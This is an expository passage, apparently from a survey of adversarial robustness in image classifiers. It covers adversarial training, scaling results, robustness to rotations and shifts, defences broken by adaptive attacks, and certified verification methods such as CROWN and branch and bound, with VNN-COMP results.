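All four record holders use a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is added to a network after adversarial training. When a filter produces a value close to its average, the technique replaces that value with the average. Suppose a filter's values average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0.2 standard deviations. Every value between 1.8 and 2.2 then becomes 2, so an attack that only moves a value within this band has no effect on later layers. The gradient is also zero inside the band, which could hinder attacks that use gradients without making the network more robust. AutoAttack partly guards against this, since one of its four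 attacks doesn't use gradients.

### More data and more computing

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far larger networks and more training images can raise robustness on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to make more. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

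loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The best way to spend extra computing power depends on the quality of the training images. With the poorest images, according to the fits, the best use of ten times the computing power is to make the network about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as many images. With good images, the best split is more even, at about 3.6 times the size and 2.7 times the images.

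Using these results, the team trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. The team estimates that human accuracy is also about 90%, because some attacked images no longer show the labelled object. Reaching that level would take a network roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of a billion, so the exact figure means little. Still, it suggests that scale alone won't close the gap with any affordable amount of computing, and the team calls for better training methods and network designs.

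Much of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack inside each training step. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes training take about nine times as much computation as usual. *SORA* (2026) proposes a method that needs less because it uses a one-step attack. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, a small network trained this way had an accuracy of 57.26% on clean images and 18.56% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, an earlier one-step method, gave 49.38% and 15.52%. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.90% with N-FGSM, compared with 35.54% with SORA. One-step training can therefore still fail badly, as it did for Mądry and colleagues in 2017.

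Ordinary training on huge collections of photographs also helps against some kinds of change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered photographs with random noise, coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, changes of artistic style, and blurring and similar corruptions. None of these changes relied on access to the models. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points in the share of images that fooled a model, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of about 13.4 points. These effects overlap because the larger models also tended to have more training data. The results don't carry over to gradient attacks in a norm ball, which reduced an ordinary CLIP encoder to 0% accuracy.

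### Training against rotations and shifts

Gradient search is bad at finding the worst rotations and shifts, so training against them needs a different method. Trying all 775 transformations on the grid for every training image would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used an approximation called worst-of-10 training. Each time an image comes up, the program makes ten randomly rotated and shifted copies, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as normal training because it needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each.

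Their other defence leaves training unchanged. At test time, the program makes several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and gives the label that the network chooses most often. Voting can help because the angles that fool a network are scattered, so a copy turned a few degrees further than the attacker's image may get the right label.

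The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under the grid search. "Wider range" means training included rotations of up to 40 degrees and somewhat larger shifts, while the attacker rotated images by at most 30 degrees.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | Grid | Grid, with voting | ImageNet, unaltered | Grid | Grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.80% | 7.85% | 75.96% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
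| Random augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 69.65% | 65.96% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 88.83% | 61.69% | 76.54% | 66.19% | 33.86% | 46.98% |
| Worst of ten | 91.34% | 69.17% | 77.33% | 76.14% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 91.00% | 71.15% | 81.52% | 74.64% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Random augmentation gave most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 but almost none on ImageNet, where accuracy rose 1.5 points under the grid search and fell 10 points on unaltered images. It even made the ImageNet network more vulnerable to shifts, with 45.72% accuracy under the worst shift without rotation, compared with 60.42% for the ordinary network. Worst-of-10 training gained 21 points under the full grid search and lost nothing on unaltered images, so robustness to rotations and shifts does not seem to require the same loss of accuracy as robustness to pixel attacks.

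On MNIST, accuracy under the grid search was already 95.79% with random augmentation. Worst-of-10 training with the wider range raised it to 97.88%, and adding voting raised it to 98.47%.

Voting works only if the network classifies most rotated copies correctly. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, voting lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.62% to 80.37%, because the network got many of the rotated copies wrong. With the ordinary MNIST network, it lowered accuracy under the grid search from 26.02% to 18.80%.

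Training the CIFAR-10 network on images with black borders and images with mirrored ones mostly removed its reliance on black borders, without requiring a stronger attack. Its accuracy under the grid search was then 56.95% with black borders and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

Engstrom and colleagues expect that a better search for the worst transformation would improve these results further, but computing time is the obstacle. GeoRobust, the efficient search tool described earlier, took 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph. At that speed, a single pass through the 1.3 million training images would take about 68 days, and training needs many passes.

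Training can also add a penalty when the network's output for an image differs from its output for the worst transformed copy, much as TRADES does for pixel changes. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) concludes that this penalty is enough to improve both accuracy and resistance to spatial changes. *Training or Architecture* (2021) compares the penalty and worst-of-10 training with rotating each image to a standard orientation before classification. Its test is stricter than Engstrom and colleagues' in one respect, because it tries rotations at every whole degree around the full circle and counts an image as wrong if any of them fools the network.

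### When one kind of robustness costs another

Training a network against one set of perturbations can make it more vulnerable to another. In the clearest case, training Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network on pixel attacks lowered its accuracy under the grid search over rotations and shifts from 26.02% to 1.20%.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Each "image" belongs to class 1 or class −1. One pixel gives strong evidence of the class, and the many others each give very weak evidence. Suppose there are 10,000 weak pixels, each averaging 0.02 in class 1 and −0.02 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The strong pixel averages 1 or −1 with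 a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign is equally reliable.

A pixel attack that lowers every value by 0.04 changes the average sum of the weak pixels from 200 to −200, which can fool a classifier that relies on them, but it hardly affects the strong pixel. A rotation or shift doesn't change the sum, because the weak pixels are interchangeable, but it can fool a classifier that relies on the strong pixel by moving that pixel to a new position. The strong pixel is then hard to find, because a value near 1 is not unusual among weak pixels with a standard deviation of 1.

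Tramèr and Boneh show that combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't solve the problem. If the attacker can move the strong pixel to N positions, then for any classifier

average of the error rates under the two attacks ≥ ½ − (a constant) / √N

With two classes, guessing has an error rate of ½. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give only 49 positions, so the bound allows a classifier to do somewhat better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their task is far simpler than classifying real images and doesn't show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

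They then trained networks on both attacks at once. They attacked each image in both ways and trained on either the result with the higher loss ("max") or both results ("avg"). They limited pixel changes to 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10, and used Engstrom and colleagues' grid search for the spatial attack. The table shows accuracy when the attacker may choose either attack for each image.

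| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Highest possible if one network matched both specialists | 91.4% | 71.0% |

Training on both attacks is clearly worthwhile. The remaining shortfall is 5 to 8 points, much less than one might expect from the artificial task. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on both attacks classified all their training images correctly under attack, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised training images because they couldn't find features that withstand both attacks.

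They also point out a trick that networks did not learn in training. On CIFAR-10, rotated or shifted images can be recognized by their black borders, so a program could send images with borders to one specialist network and the rest to another. This would do as well on average as the two specialists do separately, but it would not make either specialist robust to an attacker who combines the two kinds of change.

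Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations by letting the attacker divide a fixed budget between two attacks. An attacker who uses half of it on movement may rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and then change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Dividing the budget between movement and pixel changes reduced the accuracy of the "max" networks from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Dividing it between two kinds of pixel change lowered the accuracy of another CIFAR-10 network only from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear classifier, the effect of a pixel change is proportional to its size, so a half-and-half mixture can do no more harm than the stronger of the two attacks at full size. But the effect of a rotation isn't proportional to its angle, and half the allowed rotation may already do most of the harm.

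#### Random movements and built-in invariance

A similar conflict arises when the rotations are random. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained networks on random rotations over increasingly wide ranges, up to the full circle. The networks' labels became steadier under random rotations but less steady under pixel attacks. Training against increasingly large pixel changes had the opposite effect. The first trend also appeared in networks with built-in equivariance to quarter turns.

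Training first for one kind of robustness and then for the other didn't help, because the networks lost the first while learning the second. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by applying a pixel attack to randomly rotated and shifted images, starting with small changes of both kinds and gradually increasing them. Their method doesn't remove the conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

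*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) explains how invariance can make a classifier fragile. A linear classifier that ignores wrap-around shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can respond only to the image's total brightness. Suppose the images are grey squares of 32 by 32 pixels, with one pixel lighter by 0.5 in one class and darker by 0.5 in the other. An attacker can cancel that difference by changing all 1,024 values by about 0.0005 each, an eighth of a brightness step. If the lighter or darker pixel were always in the same place, a classifier that used only that pixel would withstand changes of almost 0.5.

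Deep networks can respond to patterns as well as brightness, so the example doesn't show how invariance affects them. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that layers with built-in equivariance to rotation or scale might resist pixel attacks even without adversarial training, because these attacks often break the natural symmetries of images. Kamath and colleagues found that robustness to pixel attacks fell as the range of training rotations grew, which suggests that much depends on how the network is trained.

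#### Larger collections of attacks

Tests with more kinds of attack show larger gaps. Talluri reports that for leading CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case robustness across several kinds of change was 23.5 points below the average. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 comparison of 16 defended networks under nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most harmful combination, the networks did worse than random guessing. Worst-case results depend on the strongest attacks included, but a good average is evidently a poor guide to them.

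Networks trained to resist one set of attacks can fail against slightly different ones. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The networks were robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks with new colours.

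## Why surviving attacks does not prove robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because allowed changes that the attack didn't try may still fool the classifier. Pixel attacks try only a tiny fraction of the allowed changes. In an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3780 different images, and AutoAttack tries several thousand of them.

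A failed attack is evidence of robustness if the attack would probably have found an error had one existed, and whether it would have depends on the network. Gradient attacks work when following the gradient leads to errors, but a defence can make the gradient useless while leaving the errors in place. Measured accuracy under attack then rises although the network is no more robust, and it falls again when someone finds a better attack.

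### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and they broke six of these completely and the other partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Their attack reduced this to 30%,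 well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient for one random draw was of little use against the next. Its creators had judged an attack over many more draws computationally impossible. But averaging the gradient over random draws, as in the attack with the printed turtle, lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third defence used a generative model to clean each image before classification, and an attack lowered its accuracy from 46% to 9%.

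The two methods that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, and the team could not lower their reported accuracy.

Hidden gradients often leave signs. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, images made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as sufficient evidence that a defense did not hide gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this evidence is not conclusive.

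### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them using only known techniques.

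One defence combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% when attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01. The table shows the results as the team improved the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
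| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Taking more than 250 steps made no further difference. A careful tester could have stopped there, concluded that the attack had converged and reported 10%.

A second defence kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then altered which values survived, making the loss jump up and down. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also been adversarially trained, so adding the defence made it less robust.

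In the third example, the reported accuracy was 57% at the usual limit and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5 per pixel. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes. The original attack was clearly failing, because of a numerically unstable series of exponentials and logarithms. After removing it and strengthening the attack, the team brought accuracy at the usual limit below 5%.

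No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so running a standard package such as AutoAttack is not enough to establish whether a new kind of defence works.

### Cases from 2024 to 2026

A defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It looked promising partly because attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do with robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They suspected that the unusual rule for combining predictions was hindering the attack, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version,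 and tested the resulting images on the real defence. When they also averaged over the random noise and ran the attack for more steps, accuracy fell to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. They used only 100 test images for each dataset, but the drops are far larger than the sampling error.

In the first version of their own report, a bug let the changes grow to ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found it. Successful attacks therefore need checking too, but anyone can easily do this by measuring the altered images and running them through the classifier, whereas a failed attack leaves nothing comparable to inspect.

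Newer defences show the same pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests ways of protecting AI agents that view web pages as images. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% and added noise kept it at 39.6%. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, accuracy was 8.3% with JPEG compression and 12.1% with added noise, on a small sample of 60 pages. Athalye and colleagues had already broken JPEG compression as a defence in 2018.

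Even an adaptive attack depends on settings the attacker chooses. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence for CLIP that includes a detector, so the attack must cause an error without triggering the detector. With no weight on evading the detector, the attack left accuracy at 39.6%. A weight of 0.1 lowered it to 27.2%, but a weight of 1 lowered it only to 34.7%. The best available upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack is therefore 27.2%, and an untested weight might lower it further.

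*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. This count is poor evidence of the failure rate, since researchers may prefer to attack defences that look weak. The nine methods from ICLR are better evidence, because Athalye and colleagues included every paper there that met their criteria. Adversarial training has held up much better, and its measured robustness is probably close to its true robustness, but this is a judgement based on years of failed attempts to break it.

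Those attempts are also becoming easier to make. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents working from a defence's paper and code broke 37% of real research implementations and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier.

### The gaps in a grid of rotations

A combination of rotation and shift is described by only three numbers, but a grid search still can't check every combination. Engstrom and colleagues treated their grid search as the ground truth when they compared attacks, though it only tested angles 2 degrees apart and, on CIFAR-10, shifts 1.5 pixels apart.

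The angles that fool a network are scattered, so it can classify an image correctly at 4 and 6 degrees but fail at 5. Suppose a network fails only within a randomly placed range 1 degree wide. The grid then has an even chance of including an angle in that range. If the failure also requires horizontal and vertical shifts that each fall within a range half a pixel wide, the chance drops to ½ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 1 in 18.

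This hardly matters for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which the grid already fools on nearly every image. But the network trained on the worst of ten transformations could have a true robust accuracy below the 69.17% it scored on the grid. A finer grid would give a better estimate but would still leave angles between its points untested.

A bound on how fast the margin can change would close the gaps. Every allowed transformation is within 1 degree and 0.75 pixels in each direction of a grid point. If the margin changes by at most K₁ per degree, K₂ per pixel sideways and K₃ per pixel vertically, then

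margin anywhere ≥ smallest margin on the grid − (K₁ + 0.75 K₂ + 0.75 K₃)

With K₁ = 0.2 and K₂ = K₃ = 0.4, the amount to subtract is 0.8. An image whose margin is above 0.8 at all 775 grid points is safe at every point between them. Halving the spacing reduces the amount to 0.4 but requires 4,941 points.

Someone must also prove these bounds for the network in question, instead of estimating them as GeoRobust does.

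### What a certificate proves

A certificate for an image x proves that the margin is positive for every x′ in S(x). A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is **sound** if the statement is true whenever the program certifies an image, and **complete** if it certifies every image for which the statement is true. Neither property is enough alone, because a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Most practical verifiers for large networks give up completeness to save time, and those based on random sampling are sound only with a stated probability. An attack's failure would count as a certificate only if the attack always found an error when one existed.

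Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, show how to prove that a network is robust to rotations. They bound how fast each pixel value can change between sampled angles, then bound the network's scores for all the images this allows. They tested a small network on 100 MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees. The network classified 98 of the upright digits correctly, and the method certified all 98. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on upright digits or fall below the certified accuracy, so it is exactly 98% on these digits, and no attack that rotates them within that range can lower it.

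The method divided the rotations into pieces of 1 degree each. With pieces of 6 degrees, it certified only 86 digits. The other 12 were just as robust, but the calculation was too coarse to prove it.

On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, another network classified 74 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and the method certified 65. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 65% and 74%. An attack that fooled the network on some of the nine correctly classified but uncertified images would lower the upper limit, and a more precise proof could raise the lower limit.

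A sound method can still have an unsound implementation. Talluri describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Such bugs are a weakness, but researchers can look for them in the program itself without anticipating every future attack.

### Objections to certificates

**Real attackers may not stay inside the perturbation set.** Gilmer, Adams and colleagues give the example of the pirate who films a television screen. A certificate for small pixel changes does not stop that pirate or prevent errors on a tilted photograph. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes an attack designed to break certified defences. If the certificate is sound, such an attack can find errors only outside the set that the certificate covers.

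Cohen and colleagues partly answer this objection by certifying robustness to rotations, changes of scale and shifts instead of norm balls. Certificates are possible for any set of changes described precisely enough to calculate with. Nobody can yet describe "every change that a viewer would accept" that precisely, so the objection stands wherever the attacker is free to invent new changes. It applies equally to measuring accuracy under a fixed kind of attack. It is much weaker when physical limits determine the set, as with the tilt of a camera on a fixed mount.

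**A certificate covers one image, but the images that matter are those the network has not seen yet.** Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates the rate for new images from the same source. A result of 98 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 93% and 99.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

However, a system can run the verifier on each new image. Suppose it receives x′, which an attacker may have made by changing each pixel of some original x by at most ε. If the verifier proves that the network gives every image within ε of x′ the same label, then F(x) = F(x′), because x is one of those images, and the attacker has not changed the label. The system doesn't need to know the original or its correct label. The label may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original.

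This works less well for rotations, because turning a picture back by the same angle doesn't restore it exactly. Interpolation has blurred it and the frame may have cut off its corners, so the original may lie just outside the set that the verifier checked. Running the verifier, if there is time, largely answers the objection for pixel changes but only partly answers it for rotations.

**A network can be proven to give the same answer even where the right answer changes.** The certified MNIST network that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined had this fault because its perturbation set was too large. Robustness claims based on surviving attacks can have the same fault. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 had a reported accuracy of over 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels of an MNIST digit, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that changing 25 pixels can change which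 digit people see.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but people have to judge whether it should be stable. For moderate rotations, that is usually easy to judge. Still, a larger certified set is not automatically better.

Proving robustness is slow, but it is getting faster. An earlier program, DeepG, took about 40 minutes per image to certify the CIFAR-10 rotations. Cohen and colleagues' method took between 2 and 8 seconds, partly because it runs on graphics processors. That is fast enough to test a network before use, but too slow to check every frame of a video.

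The loss of accuracy is harder to reduce, and it remains a valid objection for detailed photographs and large networks. The networks in these tests are small, and ordinary networks score well above 74% on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained for certification classified only 26% of unaltered images correctly. Cohen and colleagues' method certified 13% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines proof, practical robustness and the ability to work with large models.

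## Certificates from computed bounds

A certificate needs a calculation that covers every allowed change at once. The usual method starts from the range of values each pixel can take, works out what each layer of the network can produce, and checks that the final margin cannot be negative.

### A network with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Both have the value 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.2, so each can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The network's margin is

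margin = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the original image, the margin is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The network is robust on this image if the margin stays positive for every allowed pair of values.

The simplest calculation keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove robustness because it is negative.

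The bound is too low because it combines two ReLU values that cannot occur together. The first ReLU equals 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.3, and the second equals 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7.

A better calculation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the pixels. The first ReLU is simply x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, since that sum is always positive here. The second has a bend at zero, so no single linear formula describes it. But a straight line that runs from 0 at the left end of the range to 0.4 at the right end never falls below it:

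ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2

Putting this line into the margin gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ½(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.7

The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are 0.3, where it equals −0.1. This is closer to the truth but still negative.

The remaining error comes from replacing the bent function with a straight line. Treating the two sides of the bend separately removes it:

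- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU is 0, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1.

These cases cover every allowed image, so the margin is never below 0.1 and the network is robust on this image. The bound is exact because the margin is 0.1 when both pixels are 0.3.

### The same steps in a full-sized network

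The interval calculation is called interval bound propagation. It needs only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary pass through the network, but its errors build up. At each layer, it treats the inputs as if they could all reach their worst values at once, so the intervals usually get wider from layer to layer.

CROWN and DeepPoly, published in 2018 and 2019, use straight lines instead. CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, until it has a lower bound of the form

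margin ≥ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The minimum of this expression over an ℓ∞ ball is its value at the original image minus ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), by the same reasoning that gives the fast gradient sign method. In the two-pixel example, the minimum is 0.3 − 0.2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = −0.1.

When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU and can be used as the lower line. The choice of slope affects the final bounds, so a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final lower bound as high as possible.

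The final step of the example, which splits a problem into cases, is called branch and bound. A verifier first tries to prove the whole problem by using lines to compute a bound. If the bound is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, makes one case for each sign, and computes a new bound for each case. Cases with a positive bound are proved, and the verifier splits the others again. With 30 such ReLUs there could be about a billion cases, but a good bound often proves a case after a few splits, so the verifier can skip all the smaller cases inside it.

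Exact solvers describe the network as a set of equations and inequalities and search for a solution with a negative margin. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each undecided ReLU a switch, a, that must be 0 or 1. In the example, with z = x₁ − x₂ and y = ReLU(z), the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.4a, y ≤ z + 0.4(1 − a)

If a is 0, they force y to be 0. If a is 1, they force y to equal z. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible y is ½z + 0.2, the sloping line from before. The solver therefore gets its quick estimates from a relaxed problem much like CROWN's, and gets the exact answer by trying both settings of the switches.

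Given unlimited time, an exact solver or a full branch-and-bound search can settle every question about a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors. In practice, both are limited by the number of undecided ReLUs, meaning those whose inputs could be positive or negative. That number grows with the size of the network and the perturbation set, since wider input ranges leave more ReLUs undecided.

### Training for provable robustness

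A network can be robust without being easy to verify. Certified training makes verification easier by including the computed bounds in the loss. For each training image, the program computes a worst-case set of scores, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. It then minimises

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss for the worst-case scores)

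κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary accuracy counts. Certified training uses a bound that may overstate the danger, whereas adversarial training uses the worst image an attack can find, which may understate it. Interval bound propagation is the usual choice because it is fast, and training has to compute the bounds millions of times. Its bounds are loose, but this matters less than it would for an ordinarily trained network because certified training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

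*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six convolutional networks trained with a recent version of this method. The table shows their accuracy under ℓ∞ changes, as measured by α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines CROWN with branch and bound. The verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

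| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, limit 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
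| TinyImageNet, limit 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, with a clean accuracy of 57.19%. The most robust network on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same limit, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The two robustness figures are not directly comparable, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound. But the clean accuracies differ by 36 points, and anyone who wants a proof at this limit currently has to give up most of that difference.

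The timeouts make it hard to tell which networks are more robust. With a limit of 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it also has more than twice as many unsettled images. If the verifier settled all the others, the wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust. Across the six networks, 2,994 images timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

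### What current verifiers can do

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks. Each question consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A program can either prove that the condition holds for every allowed input or give a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost.

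α,β-CROWN won in July 2026, as it had the year before according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

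Many of the questions are about aircraft control, power grids and other subjects unrelated to photographs. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight tests that use images.

| Test | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
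| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| The six networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the people who set the questions chose hard ones. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests, they removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. For the networks with certified training, they included 18 questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

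The results show how much branch and bound adds. The organisers entered a simple program, SuperSimple, that runs PGD to look for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests, it found almost as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing. These tests excluded easy images, which makes the comparison harsh on SuperSimple. On a test with networks that recognise malware from images, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 cases that α,β-CROWN proved, so splitting is evidently less important there.

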